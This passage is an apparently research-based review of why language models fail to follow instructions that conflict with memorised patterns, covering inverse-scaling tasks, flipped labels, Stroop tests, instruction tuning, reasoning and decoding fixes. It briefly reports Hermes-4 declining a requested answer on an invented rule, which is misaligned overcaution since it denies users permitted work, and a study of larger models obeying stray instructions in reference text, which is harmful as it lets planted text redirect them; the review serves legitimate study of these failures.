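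A U-shaped curve can still end below its starting point. In four of the six U-shaped tasks, including Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest model scored 55% on Memo Trap and may have been doing little more than guessing, so its higher score may not reflect greater ability. But the largest model scored below 50%, so it still preferred the familiar ending on most items. Other kinds of task can show a much fuller recovery. On Hindsight Neglect, where the model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, PaLM's score fell to 20% and then rose to 88%.

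### The same models with more text

A company that builds a larger model often trains it on more text as well, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, separated them with Pythia, a set of eight open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. All eight learned from the same collection of 300 billion tokens, and their developers published copies saved during training. Michaelov and Bergen tested each model at eight points, from 4 billion tokens to the full 300 billion, and fitted an equation to the results:

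predicted accuracy = a × log(size) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(size) × log(tokens)

All quantities are measured relative to their averages. A negative a means that accuracy falls as models grow, and a negative b means that it falls as they are trained on more text. A negative c means that additional text harms accuracy more in larger models.

| Task | Larger model (a) | More text (b) | Combined effect (c) |
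|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Resisting Correction | Better | Better | Not reliable |
| Redefine | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |

The Memo Trap result is the clearest sign so far that exposure to text strengthens this response, because it comes from measuring the same network at different points in its training. This resembles overtraining more closely than comparing separate models does. But each model's general abilities were changing too, and the researchers did not count how often the proverbs appeared in the training text. The equation also treats the 64 measurements as independent, although they come from only eight training runs, so its significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

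On the Resisting Correction task, smaller Pythia models kept improving at copying text without correcting its errors, while the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse towards the end of its training. In a similar analysis of Anthropic's models by the prize organisers, only the largest, with 52 billion parameters, began to decline on this task, so testing only smaller models would not have revealed the problem.

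The Pythia results are consistent with the recovery in PaLM. Training the largest Pythia model took roughly 22 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), less than the 37 used to train the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model. The Pythia study therefore covers only amounts of training compute below the level at which PaLM's accuracy on Memo Trap began to rise.

### Learning to call good reviews bad

Experiments with flipped labels measure more directly how well a model can follow the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models solved examples with the labels reversed, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, then asked them to label a new review. They gave 16 examples per label and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model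 that fully adopted the reversal would score close to 0%, one that ignored it would score as usual, and one that guessed would score 50%.

Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. A perfect reversal would have produced 9.7%. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a learned meaning emerges with scale. But size alone was not enough, because even the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing.

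They also replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Models have no strong prior about which reviews are "foo", so this version mostly measures how well they learn from the prompt. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion weights but did well at 540 billion. This supports the toy example's assumption that a model's use of the prompt can grow sharply at a late stage.

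Later work makes the boundary between small and large models less clear. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% correctly after seeing eight correctly labelled examples, but only 47.4% after seeing eight with reversed labels. The reversed examples had a large effect, but the model did not adopt the reversal consistently. Krishna Kumar also reports that models never overrode the meaning of the labels, but the measure could only have given zero, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and its opposite. The prompts told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, so a model that gave the true label was following its written instruction.

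The number of examples and the type of task matter too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to flip its labels than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion weights learned some tasks with flipped labels.

A model succeeds on flipped-label tests by following the pattern in the prompt, whereas following the pattern was the mistake in the experiments with scripted replies. A model that gets better at picking up patterns in the prompt could therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second. This may partly explain why general ability predicted resistance to repeated replies so poorly.

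*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports a related failure that is more common in larger models. Models received reference text containing stray instructions and had to treat those instructions as part of the text instead of obeying them. Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning, the success rate fell from 66% at 0.6 billion weights to 38% at 235 billion. The task has no competing memorized answer. The larger models seem to be too ready to follow instructions, which is nearly the opposite of reciting a proverb when asked for something else.

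### Stroop tests for models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion weights. In their Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink colour, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word.

| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict | Increase in errors |
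|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% correct | 55.5% correct | 37.1 points |
| People | 97.6% correct | 92.5% correct | 5.1 points |

When the two conflicted, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Interference from the conflict was 32 percentage points greater in models than in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, this difference was 4.3 points (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2), and only three of the nine showed more interference than people did.

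Larger and smaller models differ strikingly, but the evidence for a trend with size is weaker than that difference suggests. Hou and colleagues fitted a line through all the models and could not reliably distinguish its slope from zero. The nine large models also come from six families, so they differ from the others in much more than size. The comparison with people is inexact too, because the human participants saw coloured ink and none took the text version.

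The text version also changes the conflict being tested. In people, the printed word triggers a reading habit built over years of practice. A language model receives both the word and the colour label as text, so it may simply be copying the wrong item from the prompt. The test then measures how well a model selects between two pieces of text, which is only part of what it needs to resist completing a memorized proverb.

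Larger models did better on some of the other tasks, but not all. In one task, the model had to respond to one colour and withhold its response to another. None of the nine large models responded when it should have held back, while people made this mistake 21% of the time. But in a task about matching letters to earlier ones, the large models' false alarm rate was 35 percentage points above the human rate, compared with 26 points for all the models together.

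Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do a Stroop task with real coloured words. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) printed ten colour words in each of ten colours, making 100 images, 90 of which had conflicting word and ink. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, identified the word in 97.8% of the conflicting images but the ink colour in only 20%. When the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP identified the ink colour about 78% of the time. The readable word therefore caused many of the errors, which is good evidence that a familiar cue triggers the response.

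Teker and colleagues also tested six models that write answers, and suggest that scale and instruction tuning reduce the interference. They base this on the results of Qwen2-VL-7B, which they describe as the largest and most heavily tuned of the six. On images where the written word conflicted with its ink colour, the model named the ink correctly 60.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the ink colour, but 31.1% of the time when a longer prompt told it to ignore the word. Its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across further wordings.

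That range is too wide to support a conclusion about size. LLaVA, which builds on a language model with 7 billion weights, named the ink color in 54.4% of the conflicting images after a vaguer question, "What color is the word in this image?" Teker and colleagues leave comparing sizes within one model family to future work. The drop after the instruction to ignore the word is more relevant to this report. It resembles the failures in which naming a forbidden word made models more likely to produce it, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

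### Instruction tuning can weaken the use of context

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that post-training at first made models more likely to do what the prompt asked, but that this gain partly reversed as training continued. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common sets of instructions and answers, and repeatedly tested them on prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining.

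The Memo Trap test was scored by whether the model's written answer contained the requested word. Llama2-7B started at 40%, rose to 70% early in fine-tuning and then declined. On questions about passages describing fictional events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, its average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed both declines.

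During tuning, Llama2-7B's overall reliance on context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Most of the gain was lost, but in this example the model still relied on context slightly more than it had before tuning.

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to a mix of two kinds of training example. In the first kind, the model needs the passage to answer the question. For example, the passage says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument Emmy played. In the second kind, the model may already have learned the answer, as when the passage and question are about Einstein.

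1. Early in fine-tuning, the model predicts the answers about people like Emmy badly. These examples cause most of the adjustment to the weights, and the model learns to use the passage.
2. As its predictions for them improve, they cause less adjustment.
3. Examples like the one about Einstein then have more influence. The model can improve on them by relying on memory, so it relies less on the passage.

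The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations for the decline, which remained when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test and when they kept only examples that came with a context. It also usually began before the model had seen the whole training set once, which makes ordinary overfitting unlikely. They derived the three-step account mathematically for a single-layer network, so applying it to full-sized models is still partly extrapolation. A similar shortcut may explain why fine-tuned agents became more likely to repeat an action from an old task, since the situation often predicted the action as well as the task did.

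Instruction tuning helped models learn from the prompt when their priors were neutral, but made them rely more on their priors when the two conflicted. In the flipped-label study, Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6% at the smallest size. But even with every label in the prompt flipped, it never followed the flipped labels often enough to score below chance, whereas PaLM's accuracy had fallen to 31%.

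Flan-PaLM's tuning examples used ordinary labels, whose meanings agreed with the answers. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although that training included none. This fits Goyal and colleagues' account, in which models come to rely on memory when they can use it to answer the training examples.

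A model may also still be able to use context but do so less in conversation. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. They compared eight pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, and in most pairs the tuned model made more errors. When they removed the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns, the tuned models improved, and some did better than their pretrained versions.

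Attention to the user's text was lower when the markers were present. Manually increasing it raised the share of key words that Llama-2-13B-Chat retrieved from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the markers. The same change slightly lowered the model's score on a task that combined retrieval with arithmetic. The hidden sentence in this test did not contradict anything the model had learned, so the errors show weaker use of the prompt rather than a stronger tendency to give a familiar answer.

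### Later tests give mixed results

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and tuned versions of three small models. Each prompt contained a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in one short sentence or in a passage that made it sound credible. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

| Model | Short sentence: pretrained | Tuned | Passage: pretrained | Tuned |
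|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject a false statement given alone, but made little difference when a passage supported the statement. Pandere and colleagues describe the rejection as sensible, and it is not a failure to follow an instruction, since the prompts did not tell the model to accept the statement. The effect may not extend to other models and questions. In the study of famous and obscure facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are also tuned, accepted nearly every false statement given alone.

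Tuning also left largely the same attention heads influencing whether the model answered from memory or from the prompt, but changed the strength of their influence. Turning off five heads that favoured the prompt reduced the share of false answers from pretrained Gemma by 83 percentage points, while turning off five random heads in late layers had little effect. Tuning therefore seems to adjust an existing competition between memory and prompt instead of building a new mechanism for following instructions.

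Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on example answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). On a dataset that Goyal and colleagues had created, the model's accuracy in using contexts that contradicted its knowledge stayed at about 80 to 90% throughout training, with no clear decline. Both the model and the training data differed from those in the earlier study, so this result does not refute the decline found there, but it shows that instruction tuning does not always cause one.

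Fine-tuning on example answers made the model more selective about which contexts it followed, so that it favoured short, fluent ones whose wording resembled the question. The effect of subsequent DPO depended on the data. DPO removed these preferences in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers had used different pairs of answers.

Other studies that follow a model through its training stages also disagree about the direction:

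- In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), fine-tuning on example answers cut OLMo-2-7B's failures to recall information from the prompt from 194 to 58 out of 400. Later stages changed little. In a different model, a long run of reinforcement learning on code lowered recall from 59% to 51%.
- *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) traces an error in OLMo 2 1B, in which seeing a move fail makes the model more likely to repeat it. The pretrained model already had this tendency. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced it only slightly, and DPO removed most of it.
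- *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied how much context came with the fine-tuning examples for Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. More context in training improved answers when the test context was helpful, but generally made them worse when it was misleading or absent.

DPO reduced the repetition of failed moves in OLMo, but in Tulu 3 it greatly increased the tendency to correct a source instead of summarizing it. The name of a training stage is therefore a poor predictor of its effect. The behavior that the training examples reinforce seems to matter more, and the same change can help or harm depending on whether the model should follow the prompt over its learned patterns.

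### Which comparisons are like with like

Some of these trends come from models that differ in only one respect, and others from models that differ in several.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights (Wei and colleagues; Jerry Wei and colleagues) | Size | Training text and procedure |
| Pythia models at one point in training (Michaelov and Bergen) | Size | Training text and its amount |
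| One Pythia model over time (Michaelov and Bergen) | Amount of text | Size |
| PaLM and Flan-PaLM (Jerry Wei and colleagues) | Instruction tuning | Pretrained model |
| Llama2-7B during tuning (Goyal and colleagues) | Amount of tuning | Pretrained model and tuning data |
| Large and small models in *CogBattery* (Hou and colleagues) | Size, family, training text and post-training | Test prompts |

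The PaLM comparison is the only one in the table that isolates size and reaches the range where performance on Memo Trap recovers. It has just three sizes, each trained once, and all date from 2022. The smallest PaLM model in the prize results does not belong in the comparison because it was trained on much less text. The best evidence that a failure can fade with size alone is therefore fairly weak, but the evidence that it can grow is stronger, since Pythia shows it across eight sizes and many points in training.

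Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, data and post-training all at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the riddles without a trick, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of the gain came from size. Claims of *inverse scaling* in recent models have the same problem. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that smaller vision-language models beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons, especially in spatial reasoning across several images, but could not separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

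A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same post-training, and score them on each prompt with and without its instruction. That would show how the prior and the effect of the instruction each change with size.

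## Effects of reasoning, examples and retraining

Developers and users can try to correct these failures without building a larger model. They can have the model reason before it answers or show it a solved example, both of which add text that may favour the instructed answer. They can also change how software chooses tokens from the model's outputs, or train the model further so that its actions depend more on the task. The results also help explain the failures. If a few sentences of reasoning are enough to produce the instructed answer, the model was capable of following the instruction with some help.

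### Longer reasoning on the prize tasks

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, so they change the margin but not the weights:

margin after reasoning = margin before reasoning + shift from the model's own reasoning

Reasoning before answering can shift a model toward the instruction or toward the learned pattern. Suppose a model is told to end "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" with "heavy" instead. If it writes "the quote must end in heavy", it repeats the instruction just before answering. If it starts by writing out the whole proverb, it also puts the usual ending, "fonder", just before the answer.

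*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports tests of three models from 2025 on nine of the prize tasks. The researchers varied the length of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning with a token budget and phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". They used the built-in low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which always reason, so only Claude's results include runs with reasoning switched off. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

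| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Memo Trap | Fell when reasoning was on, then held steady | Rose | Rose |
| Redefine | Rose | Steady | Steady |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Rose | Steady or rose | Steady or rose |

Accuracy hardly changed on the other five tasks, in several cases because it was already close to 100%. More computation in training had made many 2022 models worse at these tasks, but 2025 models rarely did worse when they used more computation to answer.

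Claude's drop on Memo Trap is the exception, and its cause is unknown. Accuracy stayed level as the reasoning grew longer, but it should have kept falling if each additional step had made the model more likely to repeat the proverb. The model may have written out the proverb early in its reasoning, or inferred that the user would prefer a real quotation. Testing these explanations would require comparing the reasoning texts with the answers.

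Reasoning can also make a model more likely to use a familiar approach. The same researchers wrote trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and worded them to resemble famous mathematical paradoxes. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on these the longer they reasoned. o3 did better when the question contained more distracting sentences. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 treated the question as a simple one.

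Yan and colleagues tested two models with and without long reasoning on the original and changed problems in RoR-Bench. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 74% to 82% on the original problems, but only from 21% to 24% on the changed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 77% to 80% on the original problems and fell from 27% to 25% on the changed ones. Reasoning helps a model carry out a method accurately, but this is little use if the model has picked a method that fits a different problem.

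### Reasoning after scripted replies

Reasoning made much more difference in the experiment where scripted replies contradicted the user's instruction. Camassa and Shiller compared two models with and without reasoning, and scored only the final answers. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction.

| Model | Fixed answers: no reasoning | With reasoning | Full responses: no reasoning | With reasoning |
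|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

Without reasoning, Hermes-4's instruction-following fell to half or less after one scripted reply, both for fixed answers and for full responses. With reasoning, this took 31 replies for fixed answers and 22 for full responses. GPT-5.2 with reasoning never fell that far within the 50 replies tested.

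Some of the gain from reasoning may come simply from repeating the instruction. A model that reasons about a request usually restates it, which puts the instruction close to the answer instead of dozens of turns back. Just asking GPT-5.2 to predict its own behaviour also made it follow the instruction more often. It would be fairer to compare against a model that sees the instruction repeated before the last question but doesn't reason.

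Camassa and Shiller publish three examples of Hermes-4 failing despite its reasoning, and in two of them the reasoning itself leads to the wrong answer. In the first, the model decided that the user must have meant French instead of Russian. In the second, the user had asked for the answer "I hate being helpful", and the researchers had scripted eight replies of "I love being helpful". The model correctly described those replies as mistakes, but then supposed that the assistant was "programmed to avoid negative statements" and concluded that it could not give the requested answer. It had treated the researchers' scripted replies as evidence about its own abilities.

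These two failures look more like bad inference than habit, because the model's answer followed from its reasoning. The third example is different because the model settled on "USA" but wrote "EU".

### Solved examples

An example can clarify an unusual request, and it also starts a pattern that the model can continue. In the scripted conversations the pattern conflicted with the instruction, but here both lead to the same answer.

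Wei and colleagues added one solved item to each prize prompt. In one version, they drew the item at random from the same task. In another, they used one hand-written item throughout, with either its answer alone or its answer and a few sentences of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the largest PaLM model.

| Task | No added example | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with reasoning |
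|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 82.7% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Memo Trap | 40.2% | 57.8% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Redefine | 44.1% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 52.2% |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others. In those runs the model wrote out its reasoning and answer, and the answer had to match exactly, whereas the other columns compare the probabilities of two fixed options.

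On the four tasks where PaLM had still shown inverse scaling, one random example made the scaling curve flat for Redefine and U-shaped for the other three, including Pattern Match Suppression. Even then, the largest model failed three quarters of the Pattern Match Suppression items.

The added example may have improved results on Resisting Correction by clarifying the instruction. The standard prompt already shows the model how to copy sentences, but those sentences typically contain no errors. The added example is a complete item, so it includes a mistake copied unchanged. A model that had interpreted "repeat the input" as allowing corrections would learn from it that the mistake should stay. Human checkers had found the prompts clear, but PaLM may have needed the example.

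Pattern Match Suppression is harder to explain in this way. The fixed example, which ended a sequence unexpectedly, helped the largest model only when it came with an explanation of why that ending was unexpected. With the explanation, the 8-billion-weight model did even better, at 87.1%, while the 62-billion-weight model scored 42.0%. Because these differences are so large and irregular, the result seems to have depended on how each model happened to use the explanation. The smallest model scored 1.8%, and Wei and colleagues think it was too limited to reason in this way.

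Examples helped less with the changed puzzles. Yan and colleagues showed the model either the original puzzle and its solution before the changed version, or other changed puzzles with their correct solutions.

| Score on changed puzzles | No example | Original puzzle shown | One other changed puzzle | Five other changed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30% | 38% | 34% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 27% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
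| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% | 19% | 31% |

Across nine models, showing the original puzzle raised scores on changed puzzles by about 5 points on average, while showing one changed puzzle raised them by about 4 and showing five by about 10. Showing the models the original and also telling them that the new wording was correct raised scores by 12.5 points and brought o1 to 49%. Even then, scores stayed more than 30 points below those on the original puzzles.

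A model given the original can compare the two versions and detect the changed word. It can also copy the old solution more easily, because the solution is now in the prompt. The small gain could be the net result of a large benefit from comparing and a large harm from copying, so it doesn't show that detecting the change matters little.

Models differed most on the puzzles with no solution. One unsolvable example together with the guarantee raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 seems to have treated every puzzle as solvable until the prompt included a counterexample.

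### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

*Trusting Your Evidence* introduced context-aware decoding, which changes neither the wording of the prompt nor the weights. At each step, software runs the model once with the full prompt and once without the part that should guide the answer. In one Memo Trap item, that part is the request for a quote ending in "early", and what remains is "Better late than". The software then combines the two raw scores of every token:

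adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the instruction − α × logit without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. A margin is a difference between two logits, so the formula can also be written as

adjusted margin = margin with the instruction + α × shift caused by the instruction

In the invented example with "heavy" and "fonder", the margin was −6.9 without the request and −1.1 with it, a shift of +5.8. With α = 1, the value the researchers chose for conflicts of this kind, the adjusted margin is −1.1 + 5.8 = +4.7. "Heavy" goes from a third as likely as "fonder" to about 110 times as likely. Any α above 0.19 would have put "heavy" ahead.

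Context-aware decoding can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. If the request had left the margin at −6.9, the shift would be zero and no value of α would help. So when the method works, that is evidence that the prompt had moved the model towards the right word, even though ordinary decoding would have produced the wrong one. This suggests that the model had registered the instruction, although part of the shift may come from the prompt naming the word.

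On Memo Trap, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26% to 51% for LLaMA-30B, from 37% to 57% for GPT-Neo 20B and from 82% to 89% for FLAN-T5 11B. Only FLAN-T5 had instruction tuning, which may be why it started highest and gained the least. In OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion weights, the gain grew with size. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. Another explanation consistent with the formula is that the instruction shifts larger models further, which gives the method more to amplify.

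This method suits Memo Trap because the request should always be followed, whereas documents in a prompt may be wrong. If a model's memory favours the true answer by a margin of +3 and a false document lowers that to −1, the document has shifted the margin by −4. With α = 1, the method adds that shift again, so the margin becomes −5 and the error gets worse. Averaging the two sets of logits would give +1 and keep the true answer.

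Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, propose switching between these two treatments at each token. Their method amplifies the document's influence when the model's top choice is more probable with the document than without it, and otherwise shifts back towards the model's memory. On questions where memory was right and the document wrong, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, without making results worse in the other cases. The models still failed to give the correct answer from memory on most of these questions, perhaps because a false document can also make a model confident.

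*CoCoA* (2025) reports that a fixed adjustment strength, α, corrects too much when the prompt and the model's memory agree, and too little when the conflict is subtle. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts from the model's attention whether there is a conflict, then sets the strength to match.

In a long conversation, the result also depends on which text the software leaves out of the second run. If it leaves out everything before the last question, it will amplify fifty scripted replies of "EU" along with the instruction to write "USA". To amplify only the instruction, it would have to leave out the instruction alone and keep the replies in both runs.

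Context-aware decoding, like weakening a memory head, can reveal an instructed answer that the model had ranked below the familiar one. Once either intervention ends, the model is no more likely to choose the instructed answer than it was before.

### Training a model to depend on its task

Retraining can have a lasting effect. Camassa and Shiller compared OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, at three stages of its post-training. After fine-tuning on example answers, it followed the instruction in 4% of trials, both with fixed answers and with full responses. Direct preference optimization raised this to 11% with fixed answers and 22% with full responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise either figure further.

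Most of the improvement came in short conversations, where the pattern was weak. After one scripted reply, preference training raised the rate for fixed answers from 43% to 85%, but by 16 replies the rate had fallen to zero for all three versions of the model.

Liu and colleagues designed a training method to reduce the persistence of old actions that they had found in fine-tuned agents. They call it Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. Negative log-likelihood is the ordinary training loss, and it is low when the model gives the recorded response a high probability. TPNLL calculates it twice for the same response and situation, once with the real task and once with a similar task taken from elsewhere in the training data:

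ratio = loss with the swapped task / (loss with the real task + 0.00001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. A ratio of about 1 means that the model finds the response equally likely under either task, so the task is not affecting its prediction. A higher ratio means that the response fits the real task better. A frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning supplies a starting ratio for each example, and the new loss penalizes any fall below it:

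penalty = max(0, log(starting ratio) − log(current ratio))

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average penalty

The ordinary loss still trains the model to reproduce the recorded response. The max(0, …) makes the penalty zero whenever the ratio is at or above its starting value, and 0.3 is the penalty's weight.

Suppose a response begins with a loss of 2.0 under the real task and 2.4 under the swapped one, a ratio of 1.2. Fine-tuning lowers the two losses to 0.50 and 0.55, so the ratio falls to 1.1. The model has learned the response almost as well for the wrong task as for the real one. The penalty is log(1.2) − log(1.1), about 0.087, which adds 0.026 to the total loss. If the loss under the swapped task had fallen only to 0.60, the ratio would still be 1.2 and there would be no penalty.

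The method only trains the model not to rate the recorded action as equally good for the original and swapped tasks. It includes no examples of what to do under the swapped task.

Liu and colleagues then tested complete runs on kinds of tasks and products excluded from the training data. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model and simulation | Ordinary fine-tuning | TPNLL |
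|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 47.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 36.8% | 40.1% |

The ScienceWorld gain is the most reliable, because results there varied by less than a percentage point between training runs. In ALFWorld, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs of ordinary fine-tuning. Three other ways of penalizing insensitivity to the task did less well on average, and on Qwen3-14B all three did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

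When the swapped tasks were picked at random instead of for their similarity, ScienceWorld success was 24.7%, no better than without the penalty. A model told to heat an egg is already unlikely to buy curtains, so it learns little from contrasting those two tasks. It learns more from two tasks that share a situation and differ in one requirement.

TPNLL also increased attention to the words of the task and made Qwen3-8B repeat fewer old actions after a task replacement. The training demonstrations were unchanged, so the persistence depended partly on whether training encouraged the model to connect actions with a goal, and practising those actions did not make it inevitable. But the model also became better at unfamiliar tasks, which may explain some of the reduction, because an agent that can work out the next step is less likely to repeat an old action.

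### When the reasoning is right and the answer is wrong

A response that disappears when the model reasons briefly resembles a default, one the model gives unless something prompts it to do otherwise. GPT-5.2's answers after scripted replies mostly fit this description. They could still reflect habit, because people can override habits by paying attention. A driver who habitually goes straight home may still remember to turn off to buy milk. The improvement with reasoning is evidence against two other explanations, that the model could not produce the instructed answer or had not understood the request.

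When a model reasons correctly but still gives the wrong response, the error is closer to a habit, or to a slip, in which someone intends one thing and does another. In two cases, the model stated the right goal immediately before acting against it. Hermes-4 wrote that its response should be "USA" and then wrote "EU", and the agent that restated its task about the safe still put the phone in the drawer.

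Other failures can easily look like this kind. Claude Opus 4 was asked to count a board game and a video game in a question that also contained irrelevant percentages. During its long reasoning, it reached the correct total of two, but then returned to the percentages, multiplied 13 by 2 and settled on 26. Its answer was wrong but matched the conclusion of its reasoning.

Induction heads, which copy what followed similar text earlier, may explain why Hermes-4's answer contradicted the conclusion of its reasoning. All eight earlier answers began with "EU", so when the model finished reasoning and started its own answer, this copying may have outweighed the reasoning. Nobody has looked inside the model to check. Chance is a less likely explanation, because Camassa and Shiller's main tests always took the most probable token.

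An experimenter could tell a habit from a slip by keeping the correct reasoning word for word and changing only the earlier replies. If the model answered "EU" after eight identical replies but not after eight varied ones, the repetition would be responsible. If it answered "EU" about equally often in both cases, the model would be bad at acting on its conclusions. Camassa and Shiller do not report how often correct reasoning came before the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether this failure is common enough to explain much of the 32% of fixed-answer trials in which Hermes-4 still did not follow the instruction.
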